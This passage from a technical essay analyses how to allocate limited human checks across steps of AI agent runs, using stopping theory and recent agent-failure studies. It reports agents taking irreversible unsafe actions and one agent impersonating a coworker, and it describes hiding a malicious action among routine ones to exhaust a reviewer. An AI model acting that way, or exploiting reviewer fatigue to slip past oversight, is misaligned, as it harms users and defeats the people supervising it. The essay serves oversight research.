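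The gain is larger when the risk is concentrated in a few steps that the operator can recognise. Suppose two of the 16 steps each fail one-third of the time and the others never fail. The chance of a run without errors is 44%, almost the same as before. If the two risky steps fall in different segments, checking every four steps takes 24.4 calls. An operator who knows which steps are risky can save the state just before each one and check straight afterwards, which takes 19.6 calls. Score-based thresholds can also exploit these differences in risk when the score is informative, but with a misleading score they could do worse than a fixed schedule. In the *RippleCP* pilot, the agent's own ratings of each step's importance tended, if anything, to be higher where a checkpoint was worth less.

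*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* points out that a scheduled review can find a failure that the agent hasn't recognised. This is an advantage over checks that the agent requests.

Evenly spaced checks do worst when some errors can't be undone. Restoring an agent's files doesn't reverse a payment or bring back deleted customer data. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money and is then restored to its state from before the transfer. When it retries the transfer, it generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment.

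The billing job has a step of this kind. Suppose each check covers all the work since the previous one, and every error before step 11 can still be fixed. Checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 then avert 31 hours of clean-up, compared with 10 hours if the engineer looks at those three steps alone. They miss the 20 hours at step 11 because the script has already changed the live records by the time the engineer looks. If the engineer instead makes the last check just before the agent runs the script, the three checks avert 50 of the 51 hours. The operator can make this change without a score, using only a list of the actions that the agent can't undo.

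## Are the steps of an agent run independent, and what if they are not?

In the billing job, the agent writes the correction script at step 8 to match the billing function from step 5, so an error in the function makes an error in the script more likely. The guarantees of one half for a single check and 0.674 for three checks assume that no such links exist.

### How much dependence can cost

If steps can depend on each other in any way, an operator with one check can guarantee only 1/n of the prophet's average in a run of n steps. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. In one version, a check at step 1 is worth 1 hour. At each later step, the value either doubles or drops to zero for the rest of the run, with equal chances. An agent could produce values like these by building on a false assumption. Each step that uses the assumption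 doubles the clean-up, until the agent throws the work away and the harm disappears.

No rule can save more than 1 hour on average here. A check at step 4 could save 8 hours, but the value lasts that long in only one run in eight. A prophet checks just before the value drops and saves an average of 6.5 hours over twelve steps. If the value instead has a 1% chance of growing a hundredfold at each step, the prophet averages 11.9 hours, so the operator gets close to one-twelfth of the prophet's average. The operator can always get at least 1/n of that average by checking one of the n steps at random.

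Entwistle and Sofronov (2025), in *Full information problem with random horizon*, trace this limit to a 1981 paper by Hill and Kertz. Two years later, Hill and Kertz (1983), in *Stop rule inequalities for uniformly bounded sequences of random variables*, found the exact bound for values with a known maximum. If the best policy averages a fraction x of that maximum, the prophet averages at most

1 + (n − 1)(1 − x^(1/(n−1)))

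times as much as the policy. Suppose values lie between 1 and 20 hours and every run has at least one step worth checking. Then x is at least 1/20, and the factor is at most 3.6 for twelve steps. In very long runs it approaches ln 20 + 1, or about 4.0. Random thresholds guarantee the same factor of 4.0 to an operator with no records at all. Records therefore add very little to the guarantee unless the operator can rule out some kinds of dependence.

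Rinott and Samuel-Cahn (1987), in *Comparisons of Optimal Stopping Values and Prophet Inequalities*, proved that a threshold rule still secures half of the prophet's average when steps are negatively dependent. Negative dependence means that a low value at one step makes high values elsewhere more likely, as when every job contains exactly one risky command. The operator may even collect more than with independent steps. If exactly one of twelve steps is worth 20 hours and the rest nothing, an operator with one check always collects 20 hours. If each step independently has a 1-in-12 chance of being worth 20 hours, the operator collects about 13 hours on average, because some runs have no such step.

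Immorlica, Singla and Waggoner (2020), in *Prophet Inequalities with Linear Correlations and Augmentations*, study positive dependence in which each step's value is a weighted sum of hidden, independent factors, such as a misread configuration file or an ambiguous instruction. If each factor affects at most s steps, or each step depends on at most s factors, the operator can guarantee a share proportional to 1/s. In general, no rule can do better.

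A single threshold can fail badly even when each factor affects only two steps. Suppose each step's value includes a small fraction of the next step's. A moderate value might then be the step's own, or it might come from a far larger value at the next step. The operator can't tell which, so a fixed threshold uses the check just before the large value arrives. The remedy is to ignore some steps at random, so that the remaining ones share fewer factors, and apply a threshold to those. For s = 2, this guarantees a share of 1/(4e), or about 9%, which is barely more than the one-twelfth that a random choice gets in a twelve-step run. But if each factor affects only a few steps, the guaranteed share approaches 1 as the number of checks grows.

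### A run of unknown difficulty

Steps can also be linked because nobody knows at the start how hard the job is. Given the difficulty, the values may be independent, but each one the operator sees is a clue to the difficulty and so to the values still to come. Mathematicians call this a mixture. For the billing job, suppose half of all jobs are quiet and half are dangerous:

| Value of a check, in hours | 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
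|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet job | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous job | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| All jobs together | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The bottom row is the history used earlier, so the pooled records look the same, but the best decisions change. Suppose the operator has one check left and sees an 8 with five steps still to come. If steps are independent, the shadow price is just under 8 hours, so the operator should check. In the mixture, an 8 occurs only in dangerous jobs, where waiting is worth 11.1 hours on average, so the operator should wait. There, the operator should check an 8 only when at most two steps remain.

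On quiet jobs, the operator should instead lower the shadow price. After nine steps worth 1 hour each, the chance that the job is dangerous is about 1 in 2,000. If a step worth 3 hours then arrives with two steps still to come, the operator should check it, because saving the check for later is worth only about 2 hours. The pooled history gives a shadow price of 5.1 hours, which would lead the operator to skip the step.

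Fischer and Schewior (2026), in *Prophet Inequalities for Mixtures of I.I.D. Random Variables*, worked out what one check can guarantee when there are k kinds of job. The operator knows the length of the run, the odds of each kind and each kind's distribution of values, which is the same at every step. With one kind, the guaranteed share is 0.745. With more kinds, it falls towards 1/e (about 0.368), and the margin above 1/e shrinks roughly as k^(−2/3), so having eight times as many kinds cuts the margin to about a quarter.

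This share comes from using the better of two variants of the secretary rule. The first variant groups similar values into bands and, after an opening stretch, checks the first step in a higher band than any before it. It does well when the best step is only a few bands above the next best. The second variant can also use the check during part of the opening stretch, if a step's value exceeds all earlier values and a randomly chosen threshold. This helps when one step's value is far above the rest.

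These rules treat the steps of a job as interchangeable, but the billing job's steps aren't, because the agent reads before it touches live data. AmaniHamedani and colleagues also cover jobs in which each step has its own distribution. With k kinds of job, the operator can then guarantee 1/(2k) of the prophet's average by preparing for the kind that contributes most to it, and no rule can guarantee more than 1/k. In their hard case, values rise steeply in every kind of job, and the kinds differ only in when the values drop to zero. This resembles the worst case, in which an adversary stops the run just after the operator decides to wait.

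The results are much better when the benchmark is the philosopher, meaning the best possible online policy. AmaniHamedani and colleagues show how to get as close as desired to the philosopher's average, even when steps depend on each other in any way. Their method starts from a simple rule with a known share α of the prophet's average. It also keeps a running forecast of the best value in the whole run, given everything seen so far. Before the run, the operator chooses at random between two rules:

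- With probability 1/(1 + ln(1/α)), use the simple rule.
- Otherwise, draw a cutoff between α and 1, with lower cutoffs more likely, and check the first step worth at least that fraction of the forecast.

This guarantees at least 1/(1 + ln(1/α)) of the philosopher's average. One round raises the secretary rule's guarantee from 1/e to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.59. For a random choice among twelve steps, one round raises the guarantee from 1/12 to 0.29. Further rounds bring the guarantee closer to 1, but each needs more computation. In a job as small as the billing example, the operator can calculate the best policy directly, with the current belief about the job's difficulty as part of the state.

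The calculation is worth doing because a rule that ignores earlier steps can lose a lot. In a three-step example by AmaniHamedani and colleagues, the best such rule collects about four-fifths as much as the philosopher, and in longer examples the gap has no limit.

### Where errors enter and how far they spread

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 on computer-use tasks in a terminal, 565 on software repairs and 102 on bioinformatics. The agents used Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if the agent's decision was wrong given what it knew at the time and led away from any solution.

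Mistakes came in clusters:

| | Software repair | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

At the software rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If these errors were independent, 55% of twelve-step runs would contain none. With the clustering in the table, 69% contain none, and the runs that do have errors have more of them. This clustering strengthens the case for sharing one budget across runs.

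Differences in difficulty between runs could explain much of the jump in the error rate after a wrong step, so the jump doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Suppose errors are independent within each run, but nine runs in ten go wrong on 2% of steps and the tenth, more difficult run goes wrong on 50%. Pooling all the runs gives an error rate of 4.6% after a correct step and 37% after a wrong one, because a wrong step probably came from the difficult run.

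Some errors do seem to cause later ones. Rahman and colleagues had language models classify each error as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. The fresh share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Two models agreed only moderately on which errors were fresh, so the exact shares are uncertain. The distinction matters to the operator because repairing an early error prevents later ones only if errors spread.

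Agents are poor at noticing their own mistakes. In 38.5% of runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged the first one. When agents did notice, an error message had usually prompted them, and they caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct on its own terms, so the end of the run showed no sign of the failure. Software agents overlooked more mistakes than computer-use agents but recovered far more often, because failing tests exposed the errors. An operator should therefore save more checks for work without automatic tests.

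A check aimed at the first mistake also can't fix every run, because about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and went wrong gradually. Finding the turning point is hard even with the whole run to read. Of six large models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the best found it in 26.8% of failed software runs, and the best on computer use found it in 32.3%. A small model trained for the job did better, so a weak score from a specialised verifier may be more useful than one from a larger general model.

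Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors to their origins in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the fault that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a further 67% of the run later. A language model annotated the runs without a human check, although the origins it identified fell within one step of existing human labels in 59% of those runs. The method is also biased towards early origins, because it selects the earliest fault that contributed to the failure and leaves out successful runs.

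The 95 runs cast doubt on the checkpoint law's assumption that each retry is an independent attempt. In 68 of them, the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents acted on this evidence in only 7. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. No response fully removed the error, and agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief. Restoring the agent's state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after a restore. The engineer should therefore tell the agent which belief or plan to drop.

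### Does the risk fall as a run goes on?

Related research studies how failure depends on the length of a task, using the hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next moment for an agent that hasn't failed yet. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant hazard fits the success rates of several agents well. With a constant hazard, each agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. An agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and at 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes.

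Later fits point to a falling hazard. They use the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports estimates by Hamilton of between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. By 2026 Ord had also concluded that agents' hazard probably falls as a task goes on. With κ at 0.7, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should succeed at 32% of two-hour tasks, instead of 25%.

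But these curves compare different tasks, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that such data can't show how the hazard changes within a single task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step in half of its tasks and a 20% chance in the other half, and that these chances stay constant throughout each task. The average hazard is still 10.5% at the first step and 3.0% among runs that survive ten steps, because most runs of the harder tasks have already failed by then.

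Both explanations lead to similar advice about spacing checks. If ten steps have passed their checks, the operator has good reason to expect fewer errors in the next ten, whether the task has become safer or was easy from the start. By the checkpoint law, the best interval between checks in the example would nearly double. This applies only to verified steps. Errors are often silent, so ten unchecked steps without visible trouble are much weaker evidence. The operator should also check before any step that the agent can't undo, however well the run has gone. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. Of these, 75% were irreversible, and many came late in a long run as the agent's context filled up.

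### Do past records carry over?

Even if an operator knows how steps depended on each other in past runs, next month's runs may follow a different distribution, especially if the type of work changes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, an agent was 1.8 times as likely to make an error after a correct step in computer use as in software repair, and an error was 2.9 times as likely to end in failure (81% against 28%). If a failed task does the same harm in both areas and checks lead to repairs equally often, a check is worth roughly five times as much in computer use. An operator who pooled data from the two areas would check software steps too often.

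When the type of work is known at the start, the operator should keep separate records for each type. This also removes one source of dependence between steps, because the operator no longer has to infer the type from the first few.

Changes in the surrounding software may matter less. Rahman and colleagues found the same general pattern under four agent frameworks, and the remaining differences varied with the task. In the study by Wang, Wen and colleagues, however, invented facts or results started 39% of failures in one of the two main systems and 7% in the other, but the systems also had different teams of agents and tasks from partly different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the software. Neither study tested whether error rates or check values from one model version predict those of the next, so an operator who changes the model should treat the old records as a forecast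 that may be wrong.

Records can be misleading even without a change. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model provider crashed the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Existing labels attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. An operator who estimates error rates from logs should remove such cases first.

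Two thresholds guarantee one half when the records are correct, but Immorlica, Singla and Waggoner show that only one of them, half the expected value of the best step, keeps its guarantee if values rise. The other threshold is the level that the best step exceeds in half of all runs. If no step was worth checking in most past runs, this level is zero, and the check can be used up on a first step worth only a few seconds of clean-up.

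In the billing job's history, where steps are independent, the best step is worth 13.2 hours on average, so the threshold is half that, 6.6 hours. If a new model's errors only increase the harm at each step, an operator who keeps this threshold still averages at least 6.6 hours with one check, even if an adversary chooses the increases. But that is half of what a prophet would average on the old values, and a prophet may average far more on the new ones. If the values fall instead, the threshold may be so high that the operator never uses the check.

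### When the length is unknown too

The best policy for the billing job also assumes that the run will last twelve steps, but the length of a run is hard to predict because agents' mistakes lengthen it. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker where a code repository was. The agent changed its own account name to the coworker's, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

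If the run's length is random but the probability of each length is known, the operator can multiply the value of waiting by the chance that the run continues. Entwistle and Sofronov apply this method to one or more picks from independent, identically distributed values. When the chance of continuing is the same after every step, an operator with one check needs only one threshold. With the billing job's history and a 1-in-12 chance of ending after each step, that threshold is 7.6 hours, so the operator should check the first step worth at least 8 hours. The check is then worth 8.3 hours on average, compared with 11.6 for a run of exactly twelve steps.

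In Entwistle and Sofronov's example, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the operator always secures at least 84% of the prophet's average with one check. Their model assumes that a run's length doesn't depend on the values. Runs that grow longer because something has gone wrong break this assumption, and an operator who relied on stopping odds from ordinary runs would then use the check too early.

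For one check, the evidence and the guarantees that remain are as follows:

| Assumption | Evidence from agent runs | Guarantee without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | Doubtful, since errors cluster | 1/(2k) with k known kinds of job; 1/n if any dependence is possible |
| Same distribution at every step | Doubtful, since fresh mistakes make up a smaller share of errors later in a run | 1/2 if the steps are independent and each distribution is known |
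| Known distribution | Plausible for one type of work; untested across model versions | A factor of 4.0 on average, with random thresholds and values between 1 and 20 |
| Known length | Weak, since mistakes can lengthen a run | The same factor of 4.0, with no warning of the end |

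## What if a check changes the rest of the run?

A competitive ratio compares two ways of choosing from the same sequence of values. For it to apply to the billing job, steps 4 to 12 would have to be the same whether or not the engineer checks step 3. But the engineer checks step 3 in order to repair it, and the agent builds its later steps on the repaired version.

Suppose that at step 3 of the billing job the agent reads the layout of the customer records and mistakes the price before tax for the amount charged. If nobody looks, the mistake goes into the billing function, the script and the live data. If the engineer looks, the agent corrects it, and later checks have less harm to avert:

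| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 not checked | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Step 3 checked and repaired | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The best three checks add up to 36 hours in the first row and 11 in the second. An operator who checks steps 5, 8 and 11 collects all 36, and one who checks steps 3, 10 and 11 collects all 11, so both match their own hindsight optimum. But the second operator does better, leaving 13 of the unchecked run's 51 hours of expected harm, compared with 15 for the first. The check at step 3 prevented 30 hours of expected harm, 3 at the step itself and 27 by making later steps safer.

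A repair can also raise the value of later checks. If the agent would have got stuck at step 3, a repair there lets it reach the live data, where there is more to check.

### What a guarantee means when the run reacts

The rising threshold with fixed levels keeps its guarantee, as it does against an opponent who reacts to every check, but the guarantee now applies only to the row that the operator's own checks produced. An operator who checks step 3 is guaranteed a share of 11 hours, which gives no information about the row with 36. The error-rate limits of Selective Strong Verification also still hold, and they are easier to interpret because they don't involve a hindsight optimum.

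Prophet inequalities don't apply here, because they assume that earlier checks don't affect the distributions of later values. The guarantee for random thresholds fails too, because it assumes that the row of values was fixed before the operator drew the thresholds.

Regret has the same problem. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that standard regret compares the player's choices with alternatives as if the adversary would still react to the original choices. An algorithm can then get low regret by making the alternatives look bad. For example, if it keeps choosing an action that gives every option the same loss in the next round, no alternative does much better. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that this kind of regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

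Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead:

policy regret = loss from the player's choices − loss from the best alternative, followed from the start

Policy regret assumes that the adversary reacts to the alternative plan as it would have if the operator had actually used it. In the billing job, the operator who checked steps 5, 8 and 11 has a policy regret of 2 hours against the plan that starts at step 3.

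No algorithm can keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every adaptive adversary. The proof uses an adversary that looks only at the player's first action. If that action is y, every action in every later round has a loss of 1. Otherwise, every later loss is 0. A player who starts with y with probability p loses about pT on average, while one who always plays another action loses nothing. Standard regret is zero here because all actions have the same loss within each round.

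The player can do better if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. The player can then repeat each choice for a block of more than m rounds and learn only from the block's average loss. Used this way, an algorithm with standard regret of order √T has policy regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give policy regret of about 10,000, compared with standard regret of about 1,000.

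For agent work, a whole run is a natural block. If a repair in one run doesn't affect other runs, the operator can choose one checking rule for each run and compare the rules by total harm. Ordinary regret over runs then equals policy regret. This works only with many runs, and the benchmark is the best rule on the operator's list.

This problem doesn't arise when checks only measure. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) divide a budget of human labels among tasks such as survey questions, where a label improves an estimate but doesn't change later answers. They assume that observations within each task are independent and come from one distribution, and prove that their policy's shortfall from the ideal allocation shrinks roughly as 1/B² for a budget B. Their setting is similar to auditing finished runs, but not to correcting an agent partway through,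 because a correction can change the rest of the run.

### How much one correction changes

Measuring the effect of a correction means running the rest of the job again. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats each step as dependent on all the steps before it, so replacing one step requires rerunning every later one. Changing a single edit can change whether the final tests pass. In a case from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a coding agent made a typo in an error message at turn 6 and failed the final tests. With a slightly different edit at the same turn, the agent produced a patch that passed. In another case, replacing a correct edit with a more aggressive one broke a test that had passed before.

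Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this on 62 failed runs in a simulated back office of an online shop. They restored the state before a chosen step, replaced one action, and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they repeated the original action and let the agent continue five times. The placebo matters because agents often recover by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps without a correction, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. An operator who credits every recovery to the check will overestimate its value.

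Thirteen models each chose a correction after seeing a whole run and knowing that it had failed. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. In a second test, supervisors watched runs unfold and could replace one action per run, just before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain on the same failures fell from 45.2 points with the full run to 30.6 live. It intervened early, on average 31% of the way through, and usually made the agent look something up, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. It did no better when it saw the full run but could change only the final action, gaining 28.1 points. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear gap between live and full-run results, so poor timing may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

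A check can also do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, allowed up to three interventions in runs of at most 15 actions. A small model predicted failure, and the system then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. They write the change in the success rate as

p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the agent's usual failure rate, r is the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue, and d is the share of successful runs that they derail. Interventions help only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on household tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so p had to exceed 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and interventions helped slightly.

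On HotpotQA questions, where agents fail less often, no intervention method beat leaving the agent alone. Even with the best method, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5%, although the model that predicted failures was accurate on held-out runs. Most of the harm came from interrupting runs in their first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added just 4 to 8 percentage points, while always choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11.

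In the *ReplayRCA* tests, by contrast, interventions in runs that were going to succeed did no measurable damage. The agents, tasks and interventions all differed between the two studies. Canale and Soulis's supervisors supplied a specific action, while Vasudev and colleagues' main tests gave the agent a second try or a general warning. Explaining the problem didn't reliably help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the general warning with a short explanation that the agent's own model wrote, one agent's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57% without interventions. Another agent's rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. An operator should therefore test interventions before relying on them. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without interventions.

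### Planning with the reaction included

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, models these reactions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each action brings a reward and a cost. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost within a limit (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*).

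In the billing job, the state would include the current step, the work so far and the chance of hidden errors in it. The actions are to check or to carry on. A CMDP limits only the average cost, so an operator with a hard cap should make the number of checks left, j, part of the state. If H(s, j) is the lowest expected harm from state s onwards, then

H(s, j) = min{ harm now + average H(next state, j) if the agent carries on, harm now + average H(next state, j − 1) if the engineer checks }

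Both the immediate harm and the probabilities of the next state depend on whether the operator checks or carries on. A check can therefore change the distribution of later values, which it did not affect in the earlier calculation for a history of independent steps, where it still used up budget. At step 3 in the example, carrying on leads to at least 11 hours of further harm and checking leads to at least 9, so the operator should check, although the row shows a value of only 3.

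The benchmark is now the best policy that accounts for the agent's reactions but can't see the future. The transitions are hard to estimate because the operator needs to know what the agent does both with and without a repair, and ordinary logs record only one. Replays with a placebo can supply the other, but each requires rerunning the rest of the job.

### Checks that overlap and checks that can wait

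Two checks that would catch the same error are worth little more than one. For example, the 8 hours at step 8 in the original row of values might be part of the 20 hours at step 11, because the engineer reads the same script twice. Checking steps 5, 8 and 11 would then avert 28 hours instead of 36. The best plan would be to check steps 5 and 11 and one of the steps worth 3 hours, which would avert 31.

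The classical bounds are too optimistic when checks overlap, because they count the same repair more than once. If three checks would all catch the same error, the operator gets only a third of the benefit counted in the bound.

The remedy is to value each check by what it adds to the checks already made. Suppose a check never adds more after other checks than it would have added before them, and that these added values, where they aren't zero, stay between v_min and v_max. The rising threshold then keeps most of its guarantee for many small checks:

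- Start with the operator's final set of checks and add the ones from the hindsight optimum.
- Each check that the operator declined adds less than the final threshold Ψ(Z) per unit of cost, so together they add at most B · Ψ(Z).
- By the earlier proof, B · Ψ(Z) is at most α times the operator's total, where α is the old factor.

The optimum is therefore at most 1 + α times the operator's total. For a value ratio of 20, the factor rises from 4.0 to at most 5.0. The argument fails when checks complement each other, for example when the operator must confirm two facts before it is safe to act.

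The same method works for the misread column, as long as a repair can only lower the value of later checks. A check at step 3 alone is worth 30 hours and a check at step 11 alone is worth 20, but together they are worth 35. When we assign values to whole sets of checks, the hindsight optimum is again one fixed number, 38 hours. But at step 3 the operator has to estimate how far the error would spread.

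Delay has the opposite effect. An engineer can often go back to a skipped step, whereas a declined item in the knapsack problem is gone. A later check is worth less, because the agent has more work to redo if the step was wrong. Suppose each step of delay takes half an hour off the value of a check. In the original row, if an operator waits until just before step 11, checking step 5 is still worth 5 hours and checking step 8 is worth 6.5. The operator can then check step 11 for its full value of 20 hours, gaining 31.5 of the possible 36 hours without a forecast or a threshold.

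More generally, suppose the operator can still check any skipped step until a known point, and waiting until then loses at most a fraction δ of the check's value. An operator who waits until that point to decide gets at least 1 − δ of the hindsight optimum for the steps so far, however widely the values range. If δ is a quarter, the operator is guaranteed three-quarters of the optimum, whereas a worst-case rule with final decisions might guarantee only a quarter. The classical bounds are therefore too pessimistic for work that the agent can redo.

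### Steps that can't be undone

A later check can't recover a file once the agent has deleted the only copy. Some existing systems already ration checks by whether an action can be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer of a coding agent's actions. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without review, because version control keeps the old versions. Shell commands and changes outside the project generally go to the reviewer, which looks for actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending internal data to outsiders.

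*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent should ask for help if some mistakes are irreparable. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these chances. A 0.1% risk per step leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

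The goal is for both this total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. They divide the possible situations into many narrow regions, each with its own safe action that gives no clue about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but together they make catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

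Their positive result needs these assumptions:

- *Local generalisation.* An action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.
- *A learnable mentor.* The agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn by standard measures. For some sets, the situations must also not concentrate too heavily on a few cases.
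- *A sense of the unfamiliar.* The agent can measure how far a situation is from those in which it has asked for help.

The agent follows policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep learning, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is far from every recorded one in which the mentor chose that action, which limits the harm of each mistake.

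If n numbers describe a situation, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a request as T^(−1/(4n+2)). For T = 1 million steps, these expressions give about 0.01 and 10% when n = 1, and 0.52 and 72% when n = 10. The bounds also include constants and logarithms, so these figures show only how fast regret and the share of requests fall. A coding agent's situation would probably take far more than ten numbers to describe, so its share of requests would fall impractically slowly.

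This first result lets later situations depend on the agent's earlier actions, but it compares the agent with the mentor only in situations the agent reached. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), removes that weakness by letting the mentor and the agent start from the same state and follow their own paths. In its example, one action leads to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. An agent in Hell does as well as a mentor placed there, because no action changes the reward, but it gets less reward at every later step than a mentor who chose Heaven.

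The proof splits the agent's shortfall into two parts: the agent reaches worse states than the mentor, and it acts worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches. If similar states lead to similar outcomes, the total shortfall is at most (T + 1) times the agent's added risk in the earlier setting, summed over all steps. That sum shrinks towards zero, so the average shortfall per step does too. The query rate falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so over a million steps the agent queries on about 3% of them when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10.

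When a check can change the rest of the run, this guarantee is much stronger than a competitive ratio on a fixed row. But it suits a long-lived agent better than one with three checks, because it doesn't limit the number of requests and the agent asks most often at the start. Plaut and colleagues also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it relies on recognising unfamiliar situations perfectly.

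### When each request tires the reviewer

The mentor in these theorems follows the same policy from the first request to the last. A human reviewer may not. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max{0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)}

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

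Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, with risk scores from simple rules and a language model. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
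| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure any human reviewer's accuracy. The result that the best share is below 100% follows largely from that curve. The risk scores are real model outputs, but one person labelled the actions and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan also found only moderate agreement among three reviewers about which actions were risky (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), but these reviewers were language models playing different roles.

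In the model, adding checks can reduce the total harm averted, even when they are free to request. Suppose that in one day an agent takes 25 risky actions, where a perfect check would avert 4 hours of harm each, and 75 routine ones, where it would avert 0.2 hours each. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees only the risky actions averts 100 hours of harm. If the reviewer sees all 100 actions in random order, the average reliability of the checks falls to 55.6%, and the reviewer averts about 64 of the possible 115 hours, 36 fewer than by checking only the risky actions.

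An operator can account for this by estimating how much each request reduces the value of later checks. Once the reviewer is past capacity, one more request lowers reliability on every later check by 2 percentage points, until reliability reaches its minimum. If a perfect reviewer would avert 100 hours in total on those later checks, the extra request loses 0.02 × 100 = 2 of those hours. The operator should skip the request if it would avert less than 2 hours itself.

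An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions when the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review. With a guard that sent 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 routine actions.

Zhang and colleagues model the decision to consult an expert who tires as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the state includes the number of cases the expert has already handled. Their simulated expert improves with practice and then gets worse. In one version, accuracy rises from 90% to 100%, then declines towards 70%. The system learns when to send an image to the expert and when to rely on its own classifier. During training, shadow prices keep its use of the expert near a target. The system outperformed earlier methods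 that assume constant accuracy. However, both the fatigue and the expert's answers were simulated, and the tests assumed no recovery within a session.

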